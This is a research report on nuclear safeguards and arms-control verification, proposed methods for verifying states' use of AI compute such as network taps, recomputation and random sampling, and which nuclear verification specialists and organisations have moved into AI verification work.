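# Nuclear Safeguards and Verification Specialists in AI Compute Verification

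## What do nuclear verification specialists do, and what is AI compute verification?

Nuclear verification specialists use declarations and evidence to judge whether a state is keeping to rules it has accepted about nuclear material or nuclear weapons. Inspectors, laboratory scientists and government officials have done this work for decades. AI compute verification is a much younger field with a similar aim. It deals with compute, meaning the specialised chips, servers and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. One party states how much compute it has and how it uses it, and another party checks. Designers of these checks usually have rivals in mind, above all the United States and China, which might accept limits on AI only if each could check whether the other was keeping them.

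People in the AI field often cite nuclear verification as their model, and some nuclear specialists have begun to work on AI. In this report, a move is completed when a person's main job changes from nuclear verification to AI verification. It is partial when the person takes a fellowship, consultancy or advisory role, or writes a paper, alongside nuclear work or between nuclear jobs. Nuclear verification includes different jobs, so what these people can bring to AI depends on which ones they have done.

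### Checks inside a state and checks between states

In their 2026 essay *Trust, but P(verify)*, Ankit Panda and James McKeon, who both come from the nuclear weapons field, distinguish two practices that writers on AI tend to conflate.

The first practice is safeguards, which Panda and McKeon describe as verification within a state. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. Its main task is to detect in good time if anyone diverts enough nuclear material to matter for a weapon. A state that refuses or violates safeguards is out of compliance.

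In arms control monitoring, states agree on a limit, such as a number of weapons or a ban on tests, and on a protocol for checking it, ideally in a binding treaty. Each state then judges whether the others are complying. These agreements follow no general template. Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had very intrusive access, whereas the monitoring network for the nuclear test ban treaty works entirely at a distance.

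Panda and McKeon observe that writers on AI usually apply the IAEA model to compute inside a state. That model requires a standing agency and states willing to open civilian sites to it. Under an arms control model, rivals must first agree with each other on what to count and how.

The IAEA's results also show that checking a declaration and ruling out secret activity are separate problems. The IAEA reported that it applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. For 75 of them, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For another 92, it could draw that conclusion only about the material the state had declared, either because it was still searching for undeclared material or because the state had not accepted the additional protocol, an agreement that gives the agency more information and access to more places. The same two problems arise in work on AI.

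### Three nuclear occupations

*A Day in the Life of a Nuclear Safeguards Inspector*, by Musoke-Zawedde and Nicula-Golovei, describes a day in the field for an IAEA inspection team, usually of two to ten people. The inspectors start with paperwork and load their instruments into a vehicle. After a drive that may last hours, they clear security, meet the plant's operator and representatives of the state, agree on an agenda and begin reading the plant's accounting records. In the afternoon they put on protective clothing and radiation monitors and work for four to six hours, carrying up to 15 kilograms of equipment. They may check the agency's cameras, examine its seals for tampering, or wipe surfaces with cotton to collect dust for a laboratory. At a spent fuel pond, they stand on a bridge over the water and count the fuel assemblies. One inspector identifies the assemblies through a camera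 while a colleague compares them with the operator's report. In the evening the team reviews the day with the plant's staff and decides who will write each part of the inspection report.

Much of this serves material balance accounting, which means comparing recorded stock and flows with a physical count to find missing material. At a large facility, the count can take up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days, according to the IAEA. The measurements are precise. The radio station WMRA (2015) reported that a specialist at a training course for inspectors could use radiation to measure the 606 grams of plutonium in a can to within a gram.

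Inspectors divide their time between fieldwork and the office. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector(P3)*, a 2024 vacancy notice, lists around 100 days of duty travel a year. In the office, inspectors review data sent back by cameras and seals, prepare for the next visit, and sit in State Evaluation Groups, which assess whether everything known about a country is consistent. Analysts who may never inspect a facility work in the same groups. Impactpool's *Safeguards Information Analyst (Open Source)(P3)*, a job board's copy of another IAEA vacancy, describes a role that involves judging the quality and reliability of open-source data, accounting data, satellite images and environmental samples. The findings go into the IAEA's annual evaluation report on each state.

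The inspection workforce is small. Musoke-Zawedde and Nicula-Golovei count around 280 inspectors in 2021, who together spent over 14,600 days in the field. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications, more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and checks on more than 24,000 seals in 2025.

Scientists at the US national laboratories build and test much of the equipment that monitoring depends on. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021) describes the work of five laboratories, though it covers programmes more than individuals' daily work. Staff at Sandia develop radiation detectors, tags and seals for present and future treaties and test them in exercises with foreign partners. Los Alamos has trained people for IAEA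 safeguards for 50 years, and its priorities include authenticating and protecting data. Researchers at Oak Ridge use a working reactor and a neighbouring processing plant as a test bed. They record signals from outside and compare them with declared operating data to learn how much an outsider could infer. Livermore's scientists model underground explosions, improve the models with field experiments, and have served on verification teams in Iraq and North Korea.

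The everyday work is to design a device, build a prototype, test it and change it. The IAEA also employs engineers who do this work in house. One of them, Chris Martinez, designs a glass seal that an inspector can leave on a container and check for damage months or years later.

Some of the devices must satisfy two parties who distrust each other. For example, an inspector may need to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how it is built. This calls for an information barrier, which is equipment that measures something secret and reveals only an agreed answer, such as yes or no.

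The third occupation is that of officials who negotiate or carry out inspections. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes the early 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections offered reassurance because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they also offered opportunities to spy. Daley writes that neither figure came from a technical expert. Negotiators had to decide how much doubt their governments could tolerate and how much access they could allow.

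Once a treaty exists, the work becomes mostly logistical. New START, the US-Russian treaty that entered into force in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Staff at the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) inspected Russian weapons and escorted the Russians who inspected American ones. Kenneth Myers, then DTRA's director, told the Senate that the agency had helped shape the treaty's inspection provisions, and that its preparations included training, mock inspections and help for the sites that would be inspected.

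Under New START, each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*. Before its first inspection, Minot, a missile base in North Dakota, had 24 hours' notice that ten Russian inspectors were coming, the magazine's *New START Comes to Minot* reports. Inspectors had precise declarations to check. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that every missile, associated launcher and bomber carried its own identifier, and that inspectors could check how many warheads a missile actually held. Under the earlier treaty, they could confirm only that it held no more than the maximum for its type. At the end of a mission, the American and Russian team chiefs both signed a factual account of what had happened on site, according to agency slides published by the Senate Foreign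 Relations Committee.

### Why compute is the part of AI to check

An AI model is a file of numbers. Anyone who has the file can copy it, and even its developers cannot reliably explain its inner workings, let alone prove them to a foreign government. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* therefore turns to the hardware and gives five reasons for doing so:

- The most advanced AI needs compute, and the amount that goes into training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.
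- Large clusters of chips take up space in data centres, which makes them easier to find than data or algorithms.
- A supplier or a government can withhold chips from a party, whereas data and algorithms spread by copying.
- Engineers can measure compute, for example in operations per second or in memory.
- Few companies have it in quantity, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

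Like nuclear material, compute is physical, countable and hard to produce. But a kilogram of plutonium is a concern wherever it is, while the same chip can run a harmless chatbot or a prohibited project. An inspector who has counted every chip still has to find out whether the chips were training a model (producing or updating it) or running inference (using a finished one), and which model it was. Developers can also rent capacity in another country. The board found no consensus that rival states could use hardware to settle such questions. Experts' estimates of what this would take ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

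The engineering firm Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, dates the start of the field to the spring of 2020, in the month before the language model GPT-3 was released. Amodo is confident that verification is possible, but it now tests some of the hardware itself, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

### One request, from declaration to recomputation

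Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how a full check might run. The paper is a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. A prover owns the chips and declares what they did, and a verifier checks the declaration. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which each party is a government colluding with all its companies. The prover wants to break the rules in secret, and the verifier wants to steal models, code and data. The verifier must therefore be able to catch a violation while learning almost nothing else.

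One assumption makes the task easier: neither side wants to be caught. Cheating does not pay when

*probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain,*

so the system can tolerate some gaps, provided that a cheat who slips once is likely to pay for it.

Suppose a user sends a question to an AI model in a monitored data centre. The question and the answer travel over a cable that connects a group of servers to the outside. A network tap on that cable copies or fingerprints the traffic so that someone can check it later. Cankaya's tap produces hashes, which are short strings calculated from pieces of data. If the data change, the hash no longer matches, and in practice nobody can work back from the hash to the data. The tap hashes the whole stream in blocks, without separating the user's question from file transfers and other customers' traffic.

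Only the hashes leave the building, over an optical fibre with a splitter that sends the same signal to the prover and the verifier. The prover recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the verifier's device has sent out nothing else. Both parties store the hashes, so the prover cannot later alter its records without creating a mismatch.

The prover keeps the original traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and writes its declaration, which Cankaya calls a manifest. In one entry, the prover might state that the hashes between two points in time belong to the answer to one numbered request.

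At any later time while the records exist, the verifier picks some hashes at random and demands the data behind them. The data go into a small, secured cluster at the prover's own site, isolated from every other network. The cluster may fill no more than three racks, and it holds at least three separate computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Cankaya prefers this duplication to a single chip acceptable to everyone because of the experience of nuclear arms control, where researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

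Inside the cluster the check has four parts:

1. Each computer confirms that the data match the stored hashes and the manifest.
2. Each repeats the declared computation, a step known as recomputation. For this the prover must supply the exact model, the type of chip, the software versions, the way the work was divided among chips and the number of requests processed together, since each of these affects how the arithmetic rounds.
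3. Each screens the result against the agreed rules, for instance whether the model was on an approved list or the use was a forbidden one.
4. The computers compare verdicts, and a result leaves the cluster only if they agree.

Repeating the computation requires fast AI chips, which nobody can fully trust. Cankaya proposes using a simple, trusted device to send the chips the computation but withhold the result that the prover claimed. A corrupted chip then cannot copy that result and can pass the check only by doing the computation.

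The check can fail in several ways. If the prover cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails outright. If recomputation gives a different output, the prover may have lied or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the computers disagree with one another, nothing leaves the cluster and an investigation begins. Cankaya does not specify what the investigation would involve, and asks what procedure the AI field could borrow from nuclear, chemical and biological verification.

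Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

*P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.*

With 300 checks, a verifier has a 95% chance of exposing a prover who falsifies 1% of records. Exposing one who falsifies 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 checks. These numbers do not depend on the total number of records, so a larger data centre does not need more checks. The calculation assumes that every check on a false record exposes it, and it covers only traffic that crossed a tap. Cankaya adds physical defences such as shielding, radio jamming and power-line filters to counter hidden channels. The design also depends on guards and cameras, continuous monitoring of the taps' cabling, and occasional inspections of the optical parts. Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya wants it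 to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, but basic facts are still missing, such as what traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre.

### The wider set of methods

Taps and recomputation are one route among several. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the problem much as the IAEA's conclusions do. A verifier must check that declared uses of compute follow the rules, and must also establish that no large undeclared uses exist, whether in known data centres or in hidden ones. The paper covers activity on the scale of thousands of chips over several months. It proposes six approaches:

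1. Security features in the chips themselves keep traces of what the chips did, for confidential analysis.
2. Network taps intercept data that pass between chips, for comparison with the declared uses.
3. Analog sensors, such as power meters, help to estimate total compute use, which the declared work must add up to.
4. Whistleblower programmes protect and encourage staff who report violations.
5. Interviews with staff may expose inconsistencies in a false account.
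6. National intelligence agencies gather evidence by their own means.

Baker and colleagues argue that, once fully developed, any one of these could verify compliance by itself, and that together they would compensate for one another's weaknesses. But they also say that a determined state could probably get around the first three until engineers make substantial progress, and that many of the technologies have not yet been built or tested against serious attacks. The three that rely on people need much less preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work, because a government that cheats may have few accomplices, or loyal ones who lie well.

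No AI treaty of this kind was in force as of early October 2026. Panda and McKeon, writing in late September, still treat such an agreement as something for governments to propose, and Cankaya introduces his paper's rules with the word "suppose". There is some demand for verification tools. Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on them. But Panda and McKeon point out that politics at home and abroad held back nuclear verification more than any shortage of technology did, and they expect the same for AI.

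## Who has moved from nuclear verification into AI verification?

A search of public sources up to early October 2026 found no one who had moved fully from nuclear verification into AI verification, but three people who had moved partly. Christina Krawec, who once analysed open sources for the IAEA, has since held AI fellowships and published a paper on AI verification. Ankit Panda and James McKeon, who have backgrounds in nuclear policy, have written about AI verification. Three others have come close to the subject but apparently have not worked on it.

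The search covered the author lists of two long reports on AI verification, the people thanked in one of those reports and in a United Nations brief, and two years of biographies from ERA, a research fellowship in AI safety and governance. It also covered profiles and interviews published by employers, institutes and a podcast. The table lists people only if such sources documented both their nuclear work and what they did afterwards.

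These sources would not show a retired inspector who privately advises an AI company or a laboratory scientist on a classified project, so the count is a minimum. ERA's lists are the best guide to how common a nuclear verification background is, because they include a short biography of each fellow. Of the 54 biographies from the summers of 2025 and 2026, only Krawec's mentions the IAEA.

| Person | Nuclear work | Later role | Output on AI verification | Kind of move |
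|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Krawec | Open-source safeguards analyst, IAEA (in post in 2018) | Founder of the consultancy Earthnote; fellowships at ERA, SPAR and GovAI | Paper on IAEA tools and AI (2026); report on watching data centres by satellite | Partial |
| James McKeon | Arms control policy, Nuclear Threat Initiative (from 2019) | Nuclear security programme officer, Carnegie Corporation; new project announced in September 2026 | Essay with Panda (2026) | Partial, from policy |
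| Ankit Panda | Nuclear weapons analyst, Carnegie Endowment | Same post | Essay with McKeon (2026) | Partial, from policy |
| Chris McGuire | Lead expert on US-Russia arms control, State Department | National Security Commission on AI, White House, chip policy | None found | Near |
| Pranay Vaddi | Senior director for arms control, National Security Council | Policy role at Sandia; post at MIT | None found | Near |
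| Sarah Case Lackner | Senior nuclear security officer, IAEA | Lead for emerging technologies at a Vienna research centre | None found | Near |

The table lists no former field inspectors and nobody whose biography mentions designing monitoring equipment. These gaps are more surprising than the small number of people listed, because both jobs have obvious counterparts in the plans for data centre visits and network taps.

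### Christina Krawec

Krawec studied international relations and music at Stanford and has a master's degree in non-proliferation and international security from King's College London. Her biographies don't all list the same former employers, and they give no dates for those jobs. The European Leadership Network's *Christina Krawec* lists the IAEA, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Google. Her biography at the Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy organisation, lists the IAEA, the US Department of Defense and Google.

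In an interview from her time in Vienna, published in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Meet the People of IAEA Safeguards*, Krawec explains that she had worked for King's College London and was doing a summer internship at Livermore before she joined the agency. Readers of her later biographies could easily mistake the internship for a career as a laboratory scientist. For a few years she had been checking the job pages of Brookhaven and Argonne, two US laboratories that advertise junior posts at the IAEA. One was open when she was looking for work, and she applied.

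Krawec was a Junior Professional Officer at the IAEA, with the title Associate Safeguards Information Officer (Open Source), in the Division of Information Management. She analysed published information about states' nuclear programmes. She gives no start or end date in the interview, but she mentions attending a workshop in Italy in 2018, after she had started, so she was at the agency that year. Gastelum, another American, held a junior open-source post there for two years, from October 2009 to October 2011. If Krawec's term was as long, she had left by the end of 2020.

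Her first documented work on AI dates from 2025, probably several years after her nuclear work. She spent some of the intervening time in other jobs, though none of the biographies describes her work at Google or for the Defense Department. She also founded Earthnote, a consultancy that analyses open sources and satellite images for think tanks, technology firms, academics and the US laboratory system.

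In the summer of 2025 she joined ERA, based in Cambridge, England. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists her as a governance fellow with a project on matching IAEA verification tools to problems in AI governance. The other 29 fellows that summer included doctoral students, software engineers, lawyers and a former diplomat. One of them, a doctoral student of the geopolitics of AI, was about to move in the opposite direction and start at Livermore.

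The project became Krawec's (2026) paper, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, in which she examines 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states and asks whether each could have a counterpart for AI. She rates a public database of open-source information, modeled on the one that the IAEA's open-source analysts maintain, as one of the most practical early steps. ERA paid for the research, and Krawec thanks two mentors, Kevin Kohler and Belinda Cleeland. She published the paper on 15 July 2026, about a year after the fellowship, in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI.

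Meanwhile, she had begun to study data centres. As a fellow of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), she contributed to a public project by the research group Epoch AI that tracks large American data centres through satellite images, permits and other open sources. A second fellowship, at GovAI in the autumn of 2025, funded her report *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published by the Federation of American Scientists. She compared satellite images of one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, Tennessee, with what the companies had announced about them. The images did not always match the announcements, and she concludes that official timelines and permits are not enough on their own.

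This report is closer to practical verification than the paper is, because Krawec checks claims about actual buildings. She acknowledges that a satellite cannot see the chips inside, and she accepts the argument AI researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz made in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips. But she maintains that images can confirm the progress of construction and support a rough estimate of capacity. Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, a paper outside AI policy, cites the report as one of a few attempts to observe data centres from space.

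Three AI fellowships and two publications make hers the most substantial case in the table. It still counts as a partial move because the fellowships were temporary and Earthnote serves nuclear clients as well as technology firms. On 26 June 2025 she gave a talk at Brookhaven on how the IAEA collects and analyses open sources. Her page at the Federation of American Scientists includes both the data centre report and a piece on satellite images of nuclear sites. AI verification has become part of her work, but none of these sources shows that it is her main employment.

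### Nuclear policy analysts who write about AI verification

James McKeon has worked on nuclear weapons issues since at least 2014, mostly in policy and advocacy. According to his profile at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), he was a researcher for the Scottish National Party in the House of Commons in 2012–2013 and a fellow at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, in 2014–2015. He then became a policy analyst at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation and political director of its sister organisation, the Council for a Livable World. In 2019 he joined NTI, where he worked on US nuclear policy, arms control with Russia, relations with China and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A later NTI profile also lists outreach to Congress.

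Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) thank McKeon, as one of their NTI colleagues, for expert advice on their report about AI and nuclear security. The report came out in November 2025, so he was probably still at NTI while they were writing it. He has since moved to a foundation, Carnegie Corporation of New York, where he is the programme officer managing the nuclear security portfolio (*James McKeon*). The profiles show long experience of the politics around arms control but mention no inspections, laboratory work or role in negotiations.

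McKeon's turn towards AI became public on 24 September 2026 with the essay he wrote with Ankit Panda. In a note above the essay, Panda announces that McKeon is preparing a new project and promises more about it towards the end, where the two propose an exchange between verification experts. Panda's note does not give an employer, start date or funder, so for now McKeon is in the table because of the essay. Even if the project became his full-time job, he would be moving from nuclear policy and grant-making rather than from inspection or treaty monitoring.

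Panda has not changed jobs and remains a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank separate from the foundation where McKeon works. Shortly before the essay with McKeon, he and Chris LaRoche published an article in *Foreign Affairs* criticizing comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. Panda and McKeon call verification one of the areas where the comparison does offer useful guidance.

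Panda had also advised on AI before that. In March 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) published a report on an expert meeting about which lessons of the nuclear age apply to AI and how AI tools might reduce nuclear risks. Panda and Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at a university centre, each wrote one of the two background papers. A month later, about 60 arms control professionals, young researchers and students attended a two-day event organised by a centre at Uppsala University, where they worked with the centre's data on arms control agreements. One of the resulting papers, *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), considers how to measure the intensity of verification in arms control and draws lessons for AI governance.

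Such meetings probably reach many more nuclear specialists than fellowships do. The count excludes attendees because going to a two-day event is weak evidence of a career move, and because the Uppsala paper is mainly about arms control agreements. A looser definition of a partial move would add some of these people, perhaps dozens, but no completed moves.

### Near cases

Chris McGuire has the government background that a move from nuclear verification to AI verification would require. *Nukes and AI*, from the podcast and newsletter ChinaTalk, introduces him as the State Department's former lead expert on US-Russia nuclear weapons and arms control policy, who later worked on chips. He also served with the National Security Commission on AI and at the White House.

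McGuire's AI work in those posts included the role of AI in nuclear weapons decisions. The commission's final report, in 2021, recommended restrictions on using AI to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. McGuire recalls suggesting at the White House in mid-2021 that the United States should say publicly that it would not use AI this way. He says some Defense Department officials found the idea odd because they could not see why anyone would want to. The government's 2022 review of nuclear policy included a commitment to keep a human in the loop. This work applied arms control experience to AI policy, but the commitment concerned the government's own weapons, and nobody was designing a way to check it.

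Chip policy brings him closer to compute verification because it produces rules about hardware that someone may later need to check. ChinaTalk's account of his career includes no verification role, so he counts as a near case. That would change if he published on verification methods or took a post in the field.

Pranay Vaddi, who appeared with McGuire, was senior director for arms control, disarmament and nonproliferation at the National Security Council. He now has a policy role at Sandia and a post at MIT. He says McGuire moved into emerging technology much earlier, while Vaddi stayed in the nuclear field. He also says that he, like many nuclear specialists who now work on AI, cannot keep up with McGuire on what AI can do for nuclear policy.

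Sarah Case Lackner left the IAEA, where she was a senior officer in the Division of Nuclear Security, and now leads work on emerging technologies at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Nonproliferation. The conference biography in IDSF's *Speaker Profile* describes her main subject as the effect of new technologies on nuclear energy, safety, security and nonproliferation. AI verification would instead apply nuclear experience to AI. Her IAEA division also differs from safeguards in that it works to protect nuclear material and facilities from theft and sabotage.

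### The people behind three reports on AI verification

The contributor lists of the main studies are less helpful than they look for finding out whether nuclear specialists are quietly moving into AI verification, although one would expect the lists to include some of them if they were.

The RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues has five authors, three from RAND, one from the University of Bristol and one from a research institute on AI verification. They thank 36 people by name without describing their backgrounds. They also interviewed 18 experts, whose names they kept confidential. According to a footnote, several of these experts were computer security specialists from universities and industry. The others may have included nuclear inspectors, but people outside the project cannot tell.

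*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has 27 authors, from institutions such as Oxford, Stanford and Harvard. The acknowledgements in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief list two reviewers and 15 participants in an expert roundtable by name only. No source consulted here confirms that anyone on these lists moved from nuclear verification into AI verification.

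That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an author's current institution often doesn't reflect their earlier career. The affiliation line in Krawec's paper, for example, lists Earthnote and ERA but not her earlier work for the IAEA.

The lists also overlap. Miles Brundage, Ben Harack and Aaron Scher are each named in all three documents, as authors, roundtable participants or people thanked for comments, and several others are named in two. The three documents are therefore closer to one sample of a small circle than to three separate samples of the field, and checking more reports by the same people would add little.

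Baker and colleagues expect experience in computer security research to be especially useful, because the task is to build software and hardware that withstand a determined opponent. They also list expertise in software, machine learning and computing hardware, but not nuclear verification. Yet they study scenarios in which a government and its companies may collude. They point out that on-site inspections become possible in these scenarios, and that computer security experts found the scenarios unlike the threats they usually consider. Arms control monitors are used to suspecting the other side as a whole, so the list may partly reflect whom the authors already knew.

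### Safeguards experts who use AI, and AI researchers who study safeguards

Nuclear specialists who take up AI seem to do so more often within their own field. In January 2025, the IAEA's safeguards department held a three-day workshop in Vienna on using AI to make its inspections and analysis more effective and efficient. The IAEA's summary, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, presents this as part of the department's duty under safeguards agreements to take account of new technology. People hired for this work learn a good deal about AI but continue to verify nuclear material.

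Gastelum's career followed this path. At the IAEA, Gastelum collected and analysed open-source information on more than 20 countries a year and helped produce a daily briefing for over 500 staff. Gastelum then worked at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US national laboratory. Gastelum's CV describes research there on information analysis technologies and computational models to support safeguards, export controls and arms control.

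Sarah Laderman is a third former open-source analyst at the IAEA and, like Krawec, was an intern at Livermore. She is now a senior analyst at Open Nuclear Network, where she studies nuclear programmes through open sources and technical analysis, according to 38 North's *Sarah Laderman*. All three had nearly the same job in Vienna, and two stayed in the nuclear field. Three careers are far too few to estimate how often such analysts move into AI, but they show that the job does not by itself lead there. Krawec had also worked at Google and set up her own consultancy before she took the fellowships, and either could have made the change easier.

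The other common path is to start in AI and then study nuclear verification. Mauricio Baker was at Stanford when he published *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), which reviews how verification worked in practice, how well it performed and the politics around it for three types of nuclear arms control agreement. The paper then considers the implications for AI, especially for development that needs thousands of chips.

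Two years later Baker was the lead author of the RAND paper, which deals with compute on the same scale. According to its statement of contributions, he designed the research method, formulated the framework, conducted the interviews and wrote most of the text. He also took part in the UN roundtable. He therefore brought nuclear lessons into AI verification through research, and has no documented post in an inspectorate or weapons laboratory. Krawec, who worked at the IAEA, cites both of his studies in her paper.

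The newest entrants resemble Baker more than Krawec. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists 24 people, none of whom mentions the IAEA or safeguards in their biography. One had worked for Sandia, but her biography does not connect that job with verification. Three others, all undergraduates in mathematics, computer science or electrical engineering, have a stated link to AI verification. One studies how training spread across many sites would affect checks on compute, another works on verifying a memory technique used in inference, and the third is due to work on verification protocols at MIRI.

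## Which organisations hired them, and whom else did they hire?

Public sources up to early October 2026 do not show any organisation hiring a nuclear verification specialist for a salaried job in AI verification. Krawec held fellowships, and Panda and McKeon wrote their essay while employed elsewhere.

Judging by published biographies, most people in salaried posts are AI safety researchers, policy analysts and engineers. Their employers draw on nuclear experience more cheaply, by reading the literature, writing with an occasional co-author from a nuclear institute, or asking experts to comment on a draft.

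### Research groups

Lisa Thiergart, who studied computer science, founded MIRI's Technical Governance Team in February 2024. As of May 2026, MIRI's team page had biographies of Thiergart, by then the former research lead, and three researchers. Aaron Scher, who focuses on verification, graduated in psychology in 2022 and then trained in AI safety. David Abecassis was previously lead designer of the video game *Teamfight Tactics*. Peter Barnett has a master's degree in physics and has published on quantum optics. None of the four biographies mentions nuclear work, but the page is not a full staff list. It omits Cankaya, who signs his system overview as a member of the team.

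MIRI's advertisements suggest why a nuclear specialist might not be hired there. The first requirement for the *Manager (Technical Governance Team)* post, in a copy from December 2025, was a strong background in AI safety. Applicants also needed either some familiarity with compute governance, AI chips or policy, or to be strong AI safety generalists. They had to broadly share MIRI's values, including its view that the world needs an "Off Switch for AI". A former treaty official could meet the policy requirement but would need retraining to meet the AI safety one. MIRI's *Technical Governance Researcher* (2025) was an on-site post in Berkeley, with visa sponsorship possible for particularly promising candidates.

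The team wants outside expertise. Cankaya published his system overview partly to get corrections from people with experience in international policy, cybersecurity and engineering, and he invites them to comment on an online forum. A nuclear specialist who answered his questions would be helping with AI verification as a volunteer. He thanks three people by name, including Scher and Baker, for feedback on the first version. He also cites two information barriers that scientists built for nuclear warheads, so some laboratory knowledge has reached MIRI through published work.

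Three of the people who wrote the working paper on verification layers were at RAND: Baker, Kulp and Heim. Baker's nuclear knowledge came from research, and no source consulted here connects Kulp or Heim with a job in nuclear verification. The paper lists the main unsolved problems and sorts them into hardware, computer science and organisation. Solving them would require people to design network taps and analog sensors, build server enclosures that resist tampering, and check that a finished chip matches its published design, and others to work out how much power a declared job should draw on a given cluster. The paper doesn't say who would employ these people, but it suggests funding from government AI institutes, philanthropists or DARPA, the US defence research agency.

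The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative works more on the politics. Its report considers five kinds of international agreement, from sharing knowledge to regulating AI. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data centre computations today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. That would require special monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had checked. Ten of the 27 authors list the initiative as an affiliation. Its co-director, Robert Trager, is an expert in diplomatic practice and institutional design, according to the Future Impact Group.

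The Oxford report has one author from a nuclear institution, Yanliang Pan, who gives the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies as an affiliation. Pan is eighth in a list that runs roughly in order of contribution, and every author contributed ideas or writing, so Pan's part may have been substantial or quite small. Co-authoring the report does not mean Pan was hired to work on it, and a post at a nonproliferation centre need not involve verification. Pan could be another partial mover, closer to Panda and McKeon than to a former inspector.

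GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, lists Rebecca Hersman as a Senior Research Scholar on its *Team* page, which gives only her name and title. If she is the Rebecca Hersman who once directed the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which inspected Russian weapons under New START, then GovAI has hired a very senior official from weapons inspection. She would still be a near case until a source shows that she works on AI verification.

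The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) aims to make third-party auditing of AI systems effective and universal. An auditor may examine a company's models and safety practices without checking what its chips did. According to *Miles Brundage (Miles)*, a profile from the AI safety mentoring programme MATS, AVERI's executive director led policy research at OpenAI and was earlier a research fellow at an Oxford institute. AVERI's director of standards, Patricia Paskov, works on evaluations of advanced AI, and MATS's *Patricia Paskov (Trish)* also lists affiliations with RAND and the Oxford initiative. Neither profile mentions nuclear verification.

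Trager also has roles at both GovAI and Oxford. The research side of the field is therefore smaller than it looks from the number of organisations, and a nuclear specialist looking for paid work has fewer independent employers to approach.

### Two pilots and the labour they need

Amodo Design is a hardware engineering company with an office in Sheffield. Its co-founder Thomas Milton studied bioengineering and worked for biotechnology, pump and surgical robotics firms before the company started in February 2022, according to The Org's *Tom Milton*. He also leads technology policy for a British project. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

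The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a statistical method for checking whether the declared model could have produced a given output. DiFR allows for the small rounding differences that can arise when chips repeat a calculation. Amodo also has separate teams or projects on packet hashing, power analysis, tap design and memory wiping.

Almost all of this is engineering. To build a tap, someone has to handle high-speed network traffic and write firmware, the low-level software that runs a device. An electrical engineer has to measure power accurately, and a machine learning engineer has to reproduce the model's calculation. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on links to the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre they monitor. Traffic between chips inside the data centre is much heavier and harder to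 tap.

Amodo Design's *AI Verification*, a general advertisement from about 10 July 2026, invites applications from software, machine learning, firmware and electrical engineers, as well as governance researchers, technical writers and leaders. Applicants need only express an interest in verification and explain what they would add. A nuclear engineer could apply, but the advertisement does not mention nuclear or treaty experience. Amodo does cite two nuclear precedents in its argument for AI verification: Project Vela, an American programme to detect nuclear tests, and the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's tests.

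Two more specific posts, both at Amodo Design, are similar. In July 2026, the company advertised for a *Firmware Engineer* with skills in embedded software and production firmware, and experience with FPGAs, chips whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure after manufacture. The post was open to anyone from recent graduates to principal engineers. For an electronics post in August, the company asked for at least three years' experience after qualification and skill in finding faults in circuits. It also does other hardware work, so these two engineers might spend only part of their time on AI verification, or none.

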